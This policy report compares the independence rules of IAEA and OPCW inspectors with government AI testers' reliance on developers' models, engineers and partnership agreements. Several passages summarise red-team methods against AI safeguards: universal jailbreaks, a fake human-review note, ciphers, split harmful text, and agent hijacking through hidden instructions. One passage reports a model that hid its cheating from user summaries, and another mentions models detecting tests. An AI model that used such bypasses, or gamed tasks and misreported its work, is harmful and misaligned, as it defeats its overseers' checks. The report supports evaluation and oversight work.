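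The rule that inspectors cannot join a challenge inspection in their own country treats nationality as a measure of loyalty, which is crude. A French chemist who had spent twenty years at a German company could join a challenge inspection in Germany, while a German who had left the country as a child could not. But the rule is easy to apply, because checking a passport doesn't require judging anyone's motives. No state had requested a challenge inspection when the British authorities wrote their guide, so the rule had not been tested in a real one, although several states, including the UK, had held practice runs with the OPCW.

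### Gifts, shares and secrets

The IAEA's 1975 regulations put all of a staff member's working time at the director general's disposal and forbid any activity incompatible with the job. Except for war service, staff may not accept an honour, gift or payment from a government or any other outside source without the director general's approval, which is allowed only in exceptional cases. The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex bars members of an OPCW inspection team from working for personal profit in the state they are inspecting. This stops an inspector from selling advice to a plant during a visit, but not from owning shares in the plant's parent company, which the annex does not mention.

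Rules like these work only if someone knows what interests the staff hold. The UN Joint Inspection Unit (2012), which reviews the management of UN bodies and related agencies, found that the IAEA then required yearly declarations of interest from directors and more senior staff, and from designated staff in finance, procurement, personnel, internal oversight and legal work. Ordinary inspectors were in none of these groups. The unit also criticised the agency for having three personnel officers double as ethics advisers, since staff who wanted to complain about a personnel decision would have to go to the people who made it. It recommended that the IAEA consider a separate ethics office. The terms on which Ian Hogarth sold his AI shares before chairing the British taskforce were more demanding than anything in the IAEA's general rules.

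The IAEA has since paid more attention to its consultants, who numbered 280 in June 2025. They are not staff and often have other clients. Member states asked the director general to ensure that using consultants did not lead to conflicts of interest or commercial advantage, and the agency strengthened the relevant terms in their contracts. It also told managers to look for such conflicts when choosing whom to hire.

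The inspectorates are stricter about secrecy than the AI testers' governments. Under the IAEA's Statute, staff may not disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information that they learn on duty. Under the broader 1975 regulations, staff may not pass on any unpublished information that they know because of their position, may never use it for private advantage, and may not publish anything based on it without written permission. These duties continue after they leave.

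The OPCW binds its staff to secrecy in two ways. Its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* forbids them to disclose confidential information to unauthorised people, even after their employment ends, and sets no date at which this duty lapses. Each staff member must also sign a personal secrecy agreement that covers the period of employment and the five years after it. *Technical Secretariat (Article VIII(D))* (2015), a chapter of the OPCW's collected legal texts, supplies standard wording for this agreement. After the five years, a former inspector presumably still has the general duty but is no longer bound by the signed agreement.

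The annex also restricts inspectors to requesting the information they need for their task and bars them from recording anything they happen to see that is unrelated to the Convention. The OPCW must tell a state at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about that state, and it considers employees' record on confidentiality when it assesses their work. If someone leaks confidential information, the director-general must investigate and impose penalties. In serious cases the director-general can lift the person's legal immunity, which allows a case in a national court.

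The inspectorates wrote these rules mainly to protect the inspected states, which would not open their plants to people who might sell what they saw. But the IAEA's version would also cover a former AI evaluator who takes knowledge of the government's tests to a developer, which American law largely allows. Under the IAEA's wording, unpublished test methods would count as information known through an official position, and using them to earn a salary would look a lot like private advantage. The rule would be hard to enforce, because an employer has little power over people who have left, and a former evaluator could steer a company's engineers towards the likely test questions without handing over any documents.

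### Limits on length of service

The IAEA and the OPCW both limit how long most professional staff may stay, which is unusual for organisations that depend so heavily on skill. The IAEA's practice comes from the line in its Statute that permanent staff should be "kept to a minimum". According to the UN Joint Inspection Unit, a normal IAEA appointment lasts five years, with an exceptional extension of up to two. The director general can then give selected staff long-term contracts, renewable up to retirement. The OPCW's limit is seven years for most staff, and all staff subject to a limit must leave when their time is up.

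A short stay weakens the hold that the organisation's leaders have over inspectors, who have no lifelong career there to protect. It also keeps inspectors technically current. The unit's report lists among the benefits a steady supply of people who come straight from laboratories and nuclear installations and are respected by their national counterparts, and the knowledge that former staff take home to their national institutions. But a fixed limit can also weaken independence, because everyone has to find another job and the obvious places to look are the ministries, institutes and companies that deal with the inspectorate. UK AISI's staff may choose to treat their work as a "tour of duty", whereas OPCW inspectors have to leave when they reach the limit.

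The organisation also loses experience because of the limit. The unit found that some key IAEA staff had left without handing over essential information, which in some cases caused serious disruption, loss of institutional memory and damage to the agency's reputation with its partners. The unit also warned that job insecurity may put off good candidates and that staff who know they will leave may feel less loyalty. Most staff who answered the unit's survey wanted to reform or abolish the policy, while most of the member states' representatives it interviewed wanted to keep it.

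In its own analysis, the IAEA compared employing two people for seven years each with employing one person for fourteen. Replacing the first employee cost an extra €74,000 but saved €150,000, a net saving of €76,000. The calculation did not include the value of the first employee's knowledge.

The IAEA makes the most exceptions to its limit on length of service in the department that most needs experience. In late 2011, 54% of the 419 professional staff in its safeguards department, which carries out the inspections, had long-term contracts, compared with 18% in the technical departments that promote and regulate the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Directors general have informally kept the overall share to about 40%. This quota has produced some arbitrary results. In one reported case, two equally competent people were both needed and recommended for long-term contracts, but one had to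 leave because the quota was full. The limit now accounts for a minority of expected departures. In June 2025, the IAEA expected to lose 360 regular professional staff over the next seven years, 277 because they would reach retirement age and 83 because they were on their final fixed-term contract.

Anyone who was an OPCW inspector when the last declared stockpile was destroyed in July 2023 will reach the seven-year limit on service by July 2030. Unless the OPCW makes exceptions or rehires former staff, it will then have no inspectors who have watched a country destroy a declared arsenal. If a new member joined with weapons to destroy, the inspectors would have to learn the work from manuals and retired colleagues.

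### Staff paid by governments

The ban on outside payments has a large exception for secondment. The 1975 regulations let the IAEA's director general accept staff on secondment and let the agency reimburse their home employers for continuing their pension and health insurance. A secondee then stays in the home employer's pension scheme while under oath to serve only the agency.

States also supply the IAEA with "cost-free experts", specialists who cost its regular budget nothing. According to *Cost-Free Experts* (2019), an IAEA brochure for member states, these posts are for skills that the agency's own staff lack or that its budget cannot pay for. The state and the agency negotiate which of three arrangements to use. Under type A, the expert is subject to the agency's staff rules and receives a salary from the agency, which the donor state refunds in full. Under type B, according to Brookhaven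 National Laboratory's *SSTS Policy Series*, the state or an organisation inside it pays the expert directly. Type C splits the cost. Brookhaven, a US government laboratory that helps to run American support for IAEA safeguards, reports that the American programme usually sponsors type A.

Type B is the closest nuclear equivalent to a developer lending an engineer to an AI tester, since the expert is paid directly from home. Even under type A, the expert knows who provides the money and where the next job is likely to be. The IAEA manages this risk by limiting what cost-free experts may do. According to Brookhaven, they may not serve as safeguards inspectors or hold supervisory or managerial posts, although they may join an inspection as technical experts. A cost-free expert could therefore help operate a measuring device at a plant, while the inspector would remain responsible for the finding.

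That line is sensible but imperfect, because an inspector who does not understand the device must rely on the expert's reading of it. Governments also gain from these placements. The IAEA's *Member States Support Programmes* lists building a state's own expertise, by placing experts and junior officers at the agency, among the benefits of a support programme, and counts 24 such programmes. Sixteen states, including China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States, have arrangements to provide junior professional officers, and states paid for 57 of these officers between June 2023 and June 2025. The IAEA thus trains young specialists at their governments' expense while checking nuclear material in some of these countries. These documents contain no sign that anyone has misused such a post, and people with this training may make a state's own records more accurate. But the IAEA depends on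 states' goodwill to supply these people, and a state can withdraw it.

### The inspectors in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM needed weapons specialists quickly, and most people with the right knowledge worked for governments that had, or had once had, such weapons. Governments lent them to the commission and generally went on paying them. The borrowed staff supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions and exposed a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied having.

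UNSCOM began intercepting Iraqi communications to learn where Iraq was hiding material, and it relied on member governments to decode and interpret the recordings. Iraq had long called the inspectors spies. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to gather information for its own purposes. That March The Washington Post, citing US government employees and documents, reported that American agents and equipment inside the UN teams had eavesdropped on the Iraqi military for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's head, replied that if this was true, Washington had made fools of him and his predecessor.

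Intelligence about Iraqi weapons and intelligence about the Iraqi army often came over the same radio channels, so some overlap was hard to avoid. But UNSCOM could not tell which purpose a technician was serving. It had not trained or paid the technicians, and they would return to the governments that had. It also could not prove its innocence to others, and several members of the Security Council already doubted its impartiality. UNSCOM's inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, and Iraq did not let them back. The reports came too late to have caused that, but they left UNSCOM with few defenders.

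In December 1999 the Security Council passed resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The resolution made the new staff international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which, like the IAEA's Statute, bans staff from taking instructions from governments. It told the chairman to recruit them from the broadest possible geographical base. They worked on UN contracts, which the UN could afford because it funded UNMOVIC from Iraqi oil revenue that it controlled. Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA for sixteen years, became chairman. His policy was to accept intelligence from governments and give none in return.

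UNMOVIC's inspectors worked in Iraq from November 2002 until March 2003, just before the United States invaded. In February Blix told the Security Council that they had found no banned weapons apart from a small number of empty chemical munitions, although Iraq had still not accounted for much of its old stock. The American and British governments did not welcome this report, and the search after the invasion found no stockpiles either. The new contracts may not explain why Blix was willing to report this, because he was an experienced official with no further career to protect and might have said the same with staff on loan from governments. There is better evidence that the reform helped to prevent spying scandals. Iraq and others still accused UNMOVIC of spying, but no scandal like UNSCOM's followed.

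The change also had a drawback. As inspections resumed, The Washington Post reported complaints that the UN had passed over some of UNSCOM's most experienced inspectors. An AI tester that refused to employ anyone from a developer would also lose expertise, and would have fewer other places to find it. The UN could hire from many governments with knowledge of weapons, but only a few companies build the most capable AI models.

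### Loyalty to an industry

Nearly all these rules guard against loyalty to a state. That suits inspectorates whose members are states, and in the nuclear field the rules also guard against some loyalty to industry, because in many countries the government owns the reactors or the fuel plants. The rules work less well for chemicals. The OPCW's routine industry inspections take place largely at private companies, and an inspector may have worked for one of them before. The Convention's rules on recruitment and team selection do not keep that inspector away from a former employer's plant or a competitor's.

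States see each proposed inspector's professional background and may object, but this would not reliably keep out biased inspectors, because an inspected state has no reason to object to someone likely to be friendly to its companies. The danger is smaller than in AI testing, since a chemical company that has declared its production correctly gains little from a lenient inspector, whereas an AI developer can gain or lose a great deal from how a tester describes its model.

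A rule against sharing the industry's outlook is even harder to write. Article II of the IAEA's Statute tasks the agency with both enlarging atomic energy's contribution to peace, health and prosperity and keeping it out of weapons. Critics have long argued that a body which promotes nuclear power is badly placed to judge it. An oath to serve only the agency's interests does not prevent this problem, because promoting the industry is one of those interests. The American AI tester is open to the same criticism because it is both industry's contact and its examiner.

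## Reliance on the developer's engineers, models and tools

Evaluators who own no shares in a developer and don't want to work there still need its help to test its model. Unless the developer has published the model's weights, it holds the only copies. It usually runs the model on its own servers, so it controls the version and settings and could read the tester's questions. Its engineers also know things outsiders don't, such as which filters are used with the model and why a test run failed.

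### What a tester needs

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester can only send questions and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, or lets the tester train the model further on the tester's own data. White-box access shows the tester all of the model's internal activity and gives much more freedom to retrain it. The developer can provide white-box access without handing over a copy of the model, because the tester can work through an interface while the model stays on the company's servers.

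Developers keep training a model until shortly before release and save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Testers want the checkpoint that the public will get, or one very close to it. Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons or break-ins, so a tester who asks the finished model to plan a cyberattack may learn only that it refuses. To measure dangerous abilities, testers also need a "helpful-only" version, which has not had that training and shows what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals.

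Testing a model's safeguards requires different information. Developers often add classifiers, smaller models that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Testers can attack these more efficiently if they know what rules the classifiers enforce and how close each attempt came to triggering them.

Recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this record can show things that the answer does not. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), UK AISI gave the model machine-learning tasks with impossibly high target scores to see what it would do when tempted to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models in the family, described its strategies as cheating in its reasoning, but often played them down or left them out in its summaries for the user. A tester with only the summaries would have missed much of this. UK AISI clearly values such records,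 since its 2026 job advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* offers recruits "unique access" to reasoning traces from several companies.

Test results also depend on how much computing the model is allowed to use. UK AISI measures this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When it tested GPT-5.5's hacking skills, it allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on short tasks and 100 million on long ones, and scores were still rising at those limits. UK AISI can run its own software on government computers, but a closed model normally runs on the developer's, so a developer that allowed too little computing would make its model look weaker than it is.

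Testers also need engineers at the company who can repair a faulty connection, switch off one filter at a time, or stop the company's security system from mistaking testers for criminals and banning them.

### The joint work of 2025

The best documented case of a developer providing nearly all of this ran from May to August 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI attacked the company's protections against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. UK AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past the protections for many forbidden requests.

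OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the model without certain guardrails, and its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. It let them read the reasoning of its safety monitor, the model that classifies whether a conversation is dangerous. It switched off some protections so the testers could probe the others separately, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

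UK AISI attacked a prototype in rounds, and OpenAI strengthened it between rounds. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations for testing based on UK AISI's findings. UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to changes in the product, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further training of the classifiers. UK AISI also found settings that let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering any moderation.

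According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the protections were substantially stronger by the end of testing. Universal attacks still existed, but finding one took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have been banned before succeeding. That conclusion depends partly on OpenAI's banning system, which the company had switched off for the testers, so they could count the warnings but did not see whether the bans would have come in time.

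The US center, then still called CAISI, tested ChatGPT Agent in July. OpenAI gave it early access, which helped it understand how the product was built, and the center attacked the product after release. It found two flaws that could have let an attacker control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The flaws were at first thought useless because of OpenAI's other security measures. The center then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent through hidden instructions, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the early misjudgement to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's own post attributes it to the center. The difference matters here because only in CyberScoop's version did the testers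 overcome the developer's reassurance.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) appeared on the same day. Anthropic had given testers models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an easy version and refine it against harder ones. It also shared the design of its safeguards, a list of known weaknesses, its detailed content rules, and its classifiers' scores for each attempt. The teams were in touch daily at the busiest times.

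The testers found that a false note claiming human review could get material past the classifiers entirely. They also hid dangerous requests in ciphers and split harmful text into pieces that looked innocent on their own. Anthropic fixed most of these problems individually, but one universal jailbreak exposed a weakness so general that the company restructured its safeguards.

These findings are too damaging to suggest that the companies' help made the testers lenient. But they concern security holes that a developer wants to find and can fix quickly, so the two sides' interests mostly coincide. Neither case shows how the partnership would handle a finding that a model should not go on sale. The detailed accounts come from the companies. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that non-public tools and details of the safeguards helped its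 tests, and refers readers to the companies' posts for the rest. NIST did the same. Who may publish such findings depends on the agreements between the two sides.

### What the 2026 system cards record

OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 describes the access the company gave both government testers. Each received a checkpoint representative of the launch version and another that refused fewer requests about hacking. The American team worked mainly with launch versions and switched to the more permissive checkpoint when the model refused a request.

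UK AISI also tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking. In six hours of expert work, it developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious query OpenAI had provided. This is probably the six-hour attack that The New York Times described. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its other outside testing campaigns.

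There is no sign that OpenAI caused the fault deliberately, but its mistake had the same effect on the test as obstruction would have. UK AISI could not fix the fault alone.

For GPT-5.6, in July, OpenAI describes giving UK AISI "extensive grey box access". UK AISI could read the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy, and the classifiers' verdicts as it worked. It found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours, and the jailbroken model seemed to be as skilled as before. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific attacks before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The testers' inside knowledge may have differed between the two models, so comparing "six hours" with "within hours" doesn't show that the safeguards had got no better.

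The time testers get varies widely. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. Four private organisations that attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards worked for more than a month from 3 June 2026. OpenAI gives no dates for UK AISI's rounds of testing on the same safeguards.

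### How help can distort a result

The choice of version can change a result the most, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tester has 100 hacking tasks and plans to warn ministers if a model solves at least half of them. The developer could supply any of three versions of the same model:

| Version supplied (invented figures) | Refused | Tried | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch version | 70 | 30 | 18 | 18% |
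| Launch version without refusals | 0 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Month-old checkpoint without refusals | 0 | 100 | 45 | 45% |

Only the launch version without refusals would prompt a warning. A bigger set of tasks would make each figure more precise but would not bring the three closer together. With the launch version, a tester could exclude the refusals and find that the model solved 18 of the 30 tasks it tried, which is also 60%. But this works only if the refused tasks were no harder than the others. If the model mostly refused the hardest ones, the correction would make it look more capable than it is. With the old checkpoint, the tester could not make any correction, because the answers give no sign that a better version exists.

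UK AISI tested an early checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on two simulated computer networks and later received a newer one. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint broke into one network in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had beaten before, in three of ten. If UK AISI had tested only the early checkpoint, it would have underestimated what the model could do.

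GPT-5.5 has two scores on what appears to be the same test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. OpenAI's system card reports that the model completed the attack in one of ten attempts, whereas UK AISI's later post reports three of ten. Chance could easily explain a gap that small, but so could a different version or setup, and outsiders cannot tell which.

The released product can also change. Anthropic put classifiers around its Claude Fable 5 model, and The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that a score without them describes a model the public cannot reach. A score with them can go out of date whenever Anthropic retunes them. Both scores are useful if the tester reports which one it measured. The score without classifiers shows what someone could do after defeating them, and the score with classifiers shows what ordinary users get.

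The same model can score differently depending on who runs it. The Decoder reports that the research group Epoch AI tested one open model, GLM-4.6, on the same science questions through 15 companies that host it. The model got about 80% right through some hosts and under 40% through others, partly because of usage limits and answers that came back empty or cut off. A government tester who connects to a developer's servers faces the same technical risks and usually cannot compare results across as many hosts.

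Short deadlines mostly make models look safer. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs. Their existing tools will find obvious weaknesses but miss subtle ones, so finding no weakness in a week is much weaker evidence than finding one. But during a long test before release, the developer may keep changing the model. Testing only at the end also misses what a model does earlier, inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught recent incidents that arose during development.

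A developer's help can also steer a tester towards certain questions. UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on the queries OpenAI had chosen, and the 2025 work on biology used OpenAI's definition of misuse. Anthropic wrote that its documents let testers aim at valuable targets "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". That saves time, but the documents are unlikely to cover a danger that the company's staff had overlooked. A tester can reduce this bias by adding its own questions, as UK AISI does with its hacking tasks and simulated networks.

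A tester that uses its own questions faces another risk, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers may see them. If the questions were then used in training, the next model would score better without being more capable, or refuse exactly the requests the tester was going to make. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that developers need protection for their models and evaluators need it for such things as secret test sets.

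Missing information can bias a comparison even when everything supplied is accurate. UK AISI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with older models but could read the full reasoning of only the new one. If the testers saw more signs of sabotage in the new model, this may be partly because they could see more of its thinking, and OpenAI's card advises caution for this reason. In another case, OpenAI told METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

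### Why testers accept the help

A tester could avoid most of these problems by refusing help and using only the public product, but its tests would probably be worse. Charnock and colleagues note that testers can try only a tiny share of the possible questions, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and hidden triggers. OpenAI says some of the failures UK AISI found would have been much harder to find without special access. The companies have an interest in saying their help is valuable, but the independent researchers and UK AISI largely agree.

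The need for deeper access is also growing because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception might behave well in tests but differently in use. Testers would not see this from its answers, but they might by examining its internal activity.

Deeper access also makes testers more dependent on the developer. A tester who relies on special configurations, weekly meetings and custom tools has more to lose if the developer withdraws them, and may get used to asking its engineers what an odd result means. Charnock and colleagues still count greater independence among the benefits of deeper access, and they are right in the sense that it can leave testers freer to reach their own conclusions, provided they can check what they receive. If an engineer says that a model failed a task because of a broken connection, for example,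 a tester with full logs and reasoning records can check this, whereas a tester with only a chat window has to believe it or ignore it.

### How nuclear inspectors check borrowed equipment

The IAEA also relies on the states it inspects, under written rules. Its 1972 model agreement for non-nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, INFCIRC/153, requires each state to keep accounts of its nuclear material. Under paragraph 7, the agency verifies the findings of the state's accounting system. It must make independent measurements and observations as part of this work, and it must take due account of how well the state's system works.

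Under paragraphs 74 and 75, inspectors may check that a plant's instruments work and are correctly calibrated. They may watch staff take samples and obtain duplicates for the agency to analyse. They may also arrange for the plant to analyse standard samples whose contents the agency already knows, so that a wrong result reveals a faulty or dishonest laboratory. The agency may use its own equipment and apply seals.

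A seal shows whether someone has opened a container since the last visit, but it does not keep anyone out. The agency's traditional metal seal is a small cap that closes over the ends of a wire threaded through the container's lid. Before issuing it, technicians photograph the irregular marks inside the cap. An inspector later cuts the wire and sends the cap to headquarters, where technicians compare the marks with the photograph. A forger would have to reproduce marks that are hidden while the seal is in place.

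Another type of seal uses a bundle of optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, and light shone through the rest makes a pattern. The inspector photographs this pattern and checks it against the seal on the next visit. Neither type shows what is in the container, so the inspector has to measure the contents before sealing it.

The agency sometimes shares equipment with the operator or the state, because in a large plant it can be impractical to install a second set of detectors in places that are highly radioactive or hard to reach. It then has to authenticate the equipment, which means making sure that the data come from the real sensor and nobody has changed them on the way. One method is to copy the signal close to the sensor, before the operator's computers handle it, and keep the electronics in a box that shows signs of tampering. Another is to sign each reading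 digitally with a secret key, so that a changed reading no longer matches its signature. Inspectors can also place a radioactive source of known strength in front of the detector and see whether it gives the right number.

To check that the detector is pointing at the right pipe, inspectors compare the plant with the design the state has declared, because authentication cannot show this.

### What AI testers could use instead

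Government AI testers already have fairly independent measuring tools. UK AISI has its own testing software and hacking tasks, and has added an open-source tool for deciding when a test has run long enough. In October 2026 it also described security changes to the environment where it tests dangerous abilities. But AI testers get whichever checkpoint the developer sends, whereas an IAEA nuclear inspector can pick drums at random from a store and weigh them.

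A developer could give the tester a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested model and later show that the public version has the same one. The fingerprint is a short number calculated from the model's weights, and it changes if any weight changes. However, only the developer can see which weights its servers are running, so the tester would have to trust the fingerprint the developer reports for the public version. The fingerprint would also stay the same if the developer changed classifiers or instructions outside the weights.

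Two technologies might remove some of the need for that trust. A secure enclave is a protected area of a chip that can certify to outsiders which program it is running. A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove mathematically that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues discuss both as ways to give testers deeper access without exposing company secrets. They think both must become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before evaluators can rely on them at scale. Enclaves, for instance, currently require all parties to be online at the same time.

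A tester can already copy the IAEA's method of using a sample with a known answer. It would run the same set of questions on the version it receives before release and on the public version, then look for differences too large to be chance. This would catch a substitution like the month-old checkpoint in the invented example if the change affected the answers, but it would not show why the versions differ or which is better protected. The questions would have to be harmless, since the public version would refuse many dangerous ones.

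The check would be most convincing if testers ran it from ordinary accounts that the developer could not link to the government. Asking harmless questions would probably not draw the developer's attention. But testers who then attacked the safeguards from the same accounts might soon lose access, because the developer's banning system would treat them like any other attackers.

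## Partnership agreements and control over what is published

Developers give testers their models, engineers' time and internal documents under agreements that both governments call partnerships. Some of these are public memoranda between ministers and chief executives, mostly about economic growth and public services. The terms of a test, such as who may see or publish the results, must be in other documents, which neither government appears to have released.

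### The British memoranda

The British government has published memoranda with three developers. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the earliest on 13 February 2025, the day before the government renamed UK AISI. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) mainly concerns the use of AI in public services, and also covers science, start-ups and supply chains. Only one bullet point covers UK AISI. Under it, Anthropic and the institute will continue their joint research on capabilities and security risks. The stated reason for reducing those risks is to enable AI's opportunities.

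The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July. Its stated aim is faster economic growth through AI, and OpenAI may take part in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has picked for data centres. On testing, the two sides "may" expand OpenAI's existing partnership with UK AISI to include a programme for sharing technical information.

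Google DeepMind made the firmest commitment. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company gives UK AISI priority technical access to its frontier models and exchanges information with it, for example on signs that AI progress is speeding up. This memorandum lasts 36 months, while the other two have no end date. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), a post on Google DeepMind's website, describes what seems to be another memorandum between the company and the institute, covering shared models and data and joint publications. The government does not appear to have published that one.

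UK AISI has only announced its partnership with Microsoft. Its May 2026 notice, *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, briefly lists the subjects: ways to evaluate dangerous capabilities, ways to test safeguards, and how chatbots affect users in sensitive situations. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* opens by promising work with the US and UK governments to test the company's frontier models, but its description of the British part mentions only research. It is therefore unclear whether UK AISI will see Microsoft's models before release.

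The three published memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. None sets a notice period for withdrawal, so either side could stop immediately without breaching them. They also have no rules on keeping test results confidential or on whether a developer may read a report before publication.

Each memorandum also leaves any binding agreements between the two sides unaffected, and the Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda refer to existing partnerships with UK AISI. Other documents therefore probably exist, and they probably include confidentiality terms, since the companies would hardly have given UK AISI their safeguard designs and a list of known weaknesses without them.

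### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The institute would get access to major new models before and after their release, do joint research with the companies, and give them feedback on possible safety improvements. The government published a description of the agreements, but apparently not the agreements themselves.

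Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these also cover testing before and after release, and evaluators from across the government may take part, including in classified settings. Their stated purposes are to share information, support voluntary product improvements, and give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. NIST added that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The companies that signed under President Biden therefore work under different terms, and outsiders cannot tell what changed.

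That same month, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing the three new agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer.

The government has also withheld the wider rules for testing. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to release key documents.

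| Agreement | Text public? | Access to models | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and Anthropic, February 2025 | Yes | Continues an earlier partnership, terms not public | None |
| UK and OpenAI, July 2025 | Yes | Possible programme for sharing technical information | None |
| UK and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Yes | Priority technical access | After 36 months |
| UK and Microsoft, May 2026 | No | Unclear | Not public |
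| US with Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024 (since renegotiated) | No | Major new models, before and after release | Not public |
| US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | No | Before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Not public |

The missing terms matter because small differences in wording can decide who controls a report. A tester that gives the developer two weeks to point out trade secrets or details that would help criminals still decides what to publish, but if the tester needs the developer's approval, the developer can block publication. Private testers have accepted both kinds of terms. METR, a nonprofit, disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text because METR had seen sensitive information. METR said none of the other reports on its website had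 needed such approval. UK AISI and CAISI publish no equivalent note with their findings, though they could add one in a sentence.

### Testers with other jobs to do

In the May announcement, NIST repeated that CAISSI is industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, research and best practice in commercial AI. Developers therefore deal with the same small office whether they want help with a new standard or have just had a model do badly in a test. According to NIST, CAISSI has also agreed to support the evaluation of AI for federal purchasing, in a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies. Its findings could affect a company's sales to the government, giving the company one more reason to contest them.

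In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promoted AI companies, bought from them and tested their models. It housed UK AISI until July 2026 and signed the three memoranda. It chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. The assistant will at first help people find work and training. When the UK government announced the OpenAI memorandum, it noted that officials already used the company's GPT-4o to sort replies to public consultations. The Google DeepMind memorandum adds a possible "Gemini for Government" offer and a version of Gemini that follows England's national curriculum.

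Under that memorandum, signing gives Google DeepMind no advantage or disadvantage in bidding for contracts, and neither side intends to do anything that would create a conflict of interest in future purchasing. The memorandum has no similar wording on testing, so it would give no guidance if UK AISI found something badly wrong with Gemini while ministers were negotiating to put Gemini in schools.

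The effect of such mixed roles is hard to predict. A minister who had put Claude on the government's website would be embarrassed by a public report that Claude gives dangerous advice, and that discourages publication. But a government that relies on Claude also has more reason than most to look for such faults. The most likely result is that the tester searches hard for faults but reports them with little publicity.

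### Money from developers

There is no sign that any developer pays for UK AISI's tests or its evaluators' salaries. Developers do pay into the Alignment Project, a fund the institute created to give grants for research on making AI systems act as people intend. The fund had more than £27 million in February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first round of grants went to 60 projects in eight countries.

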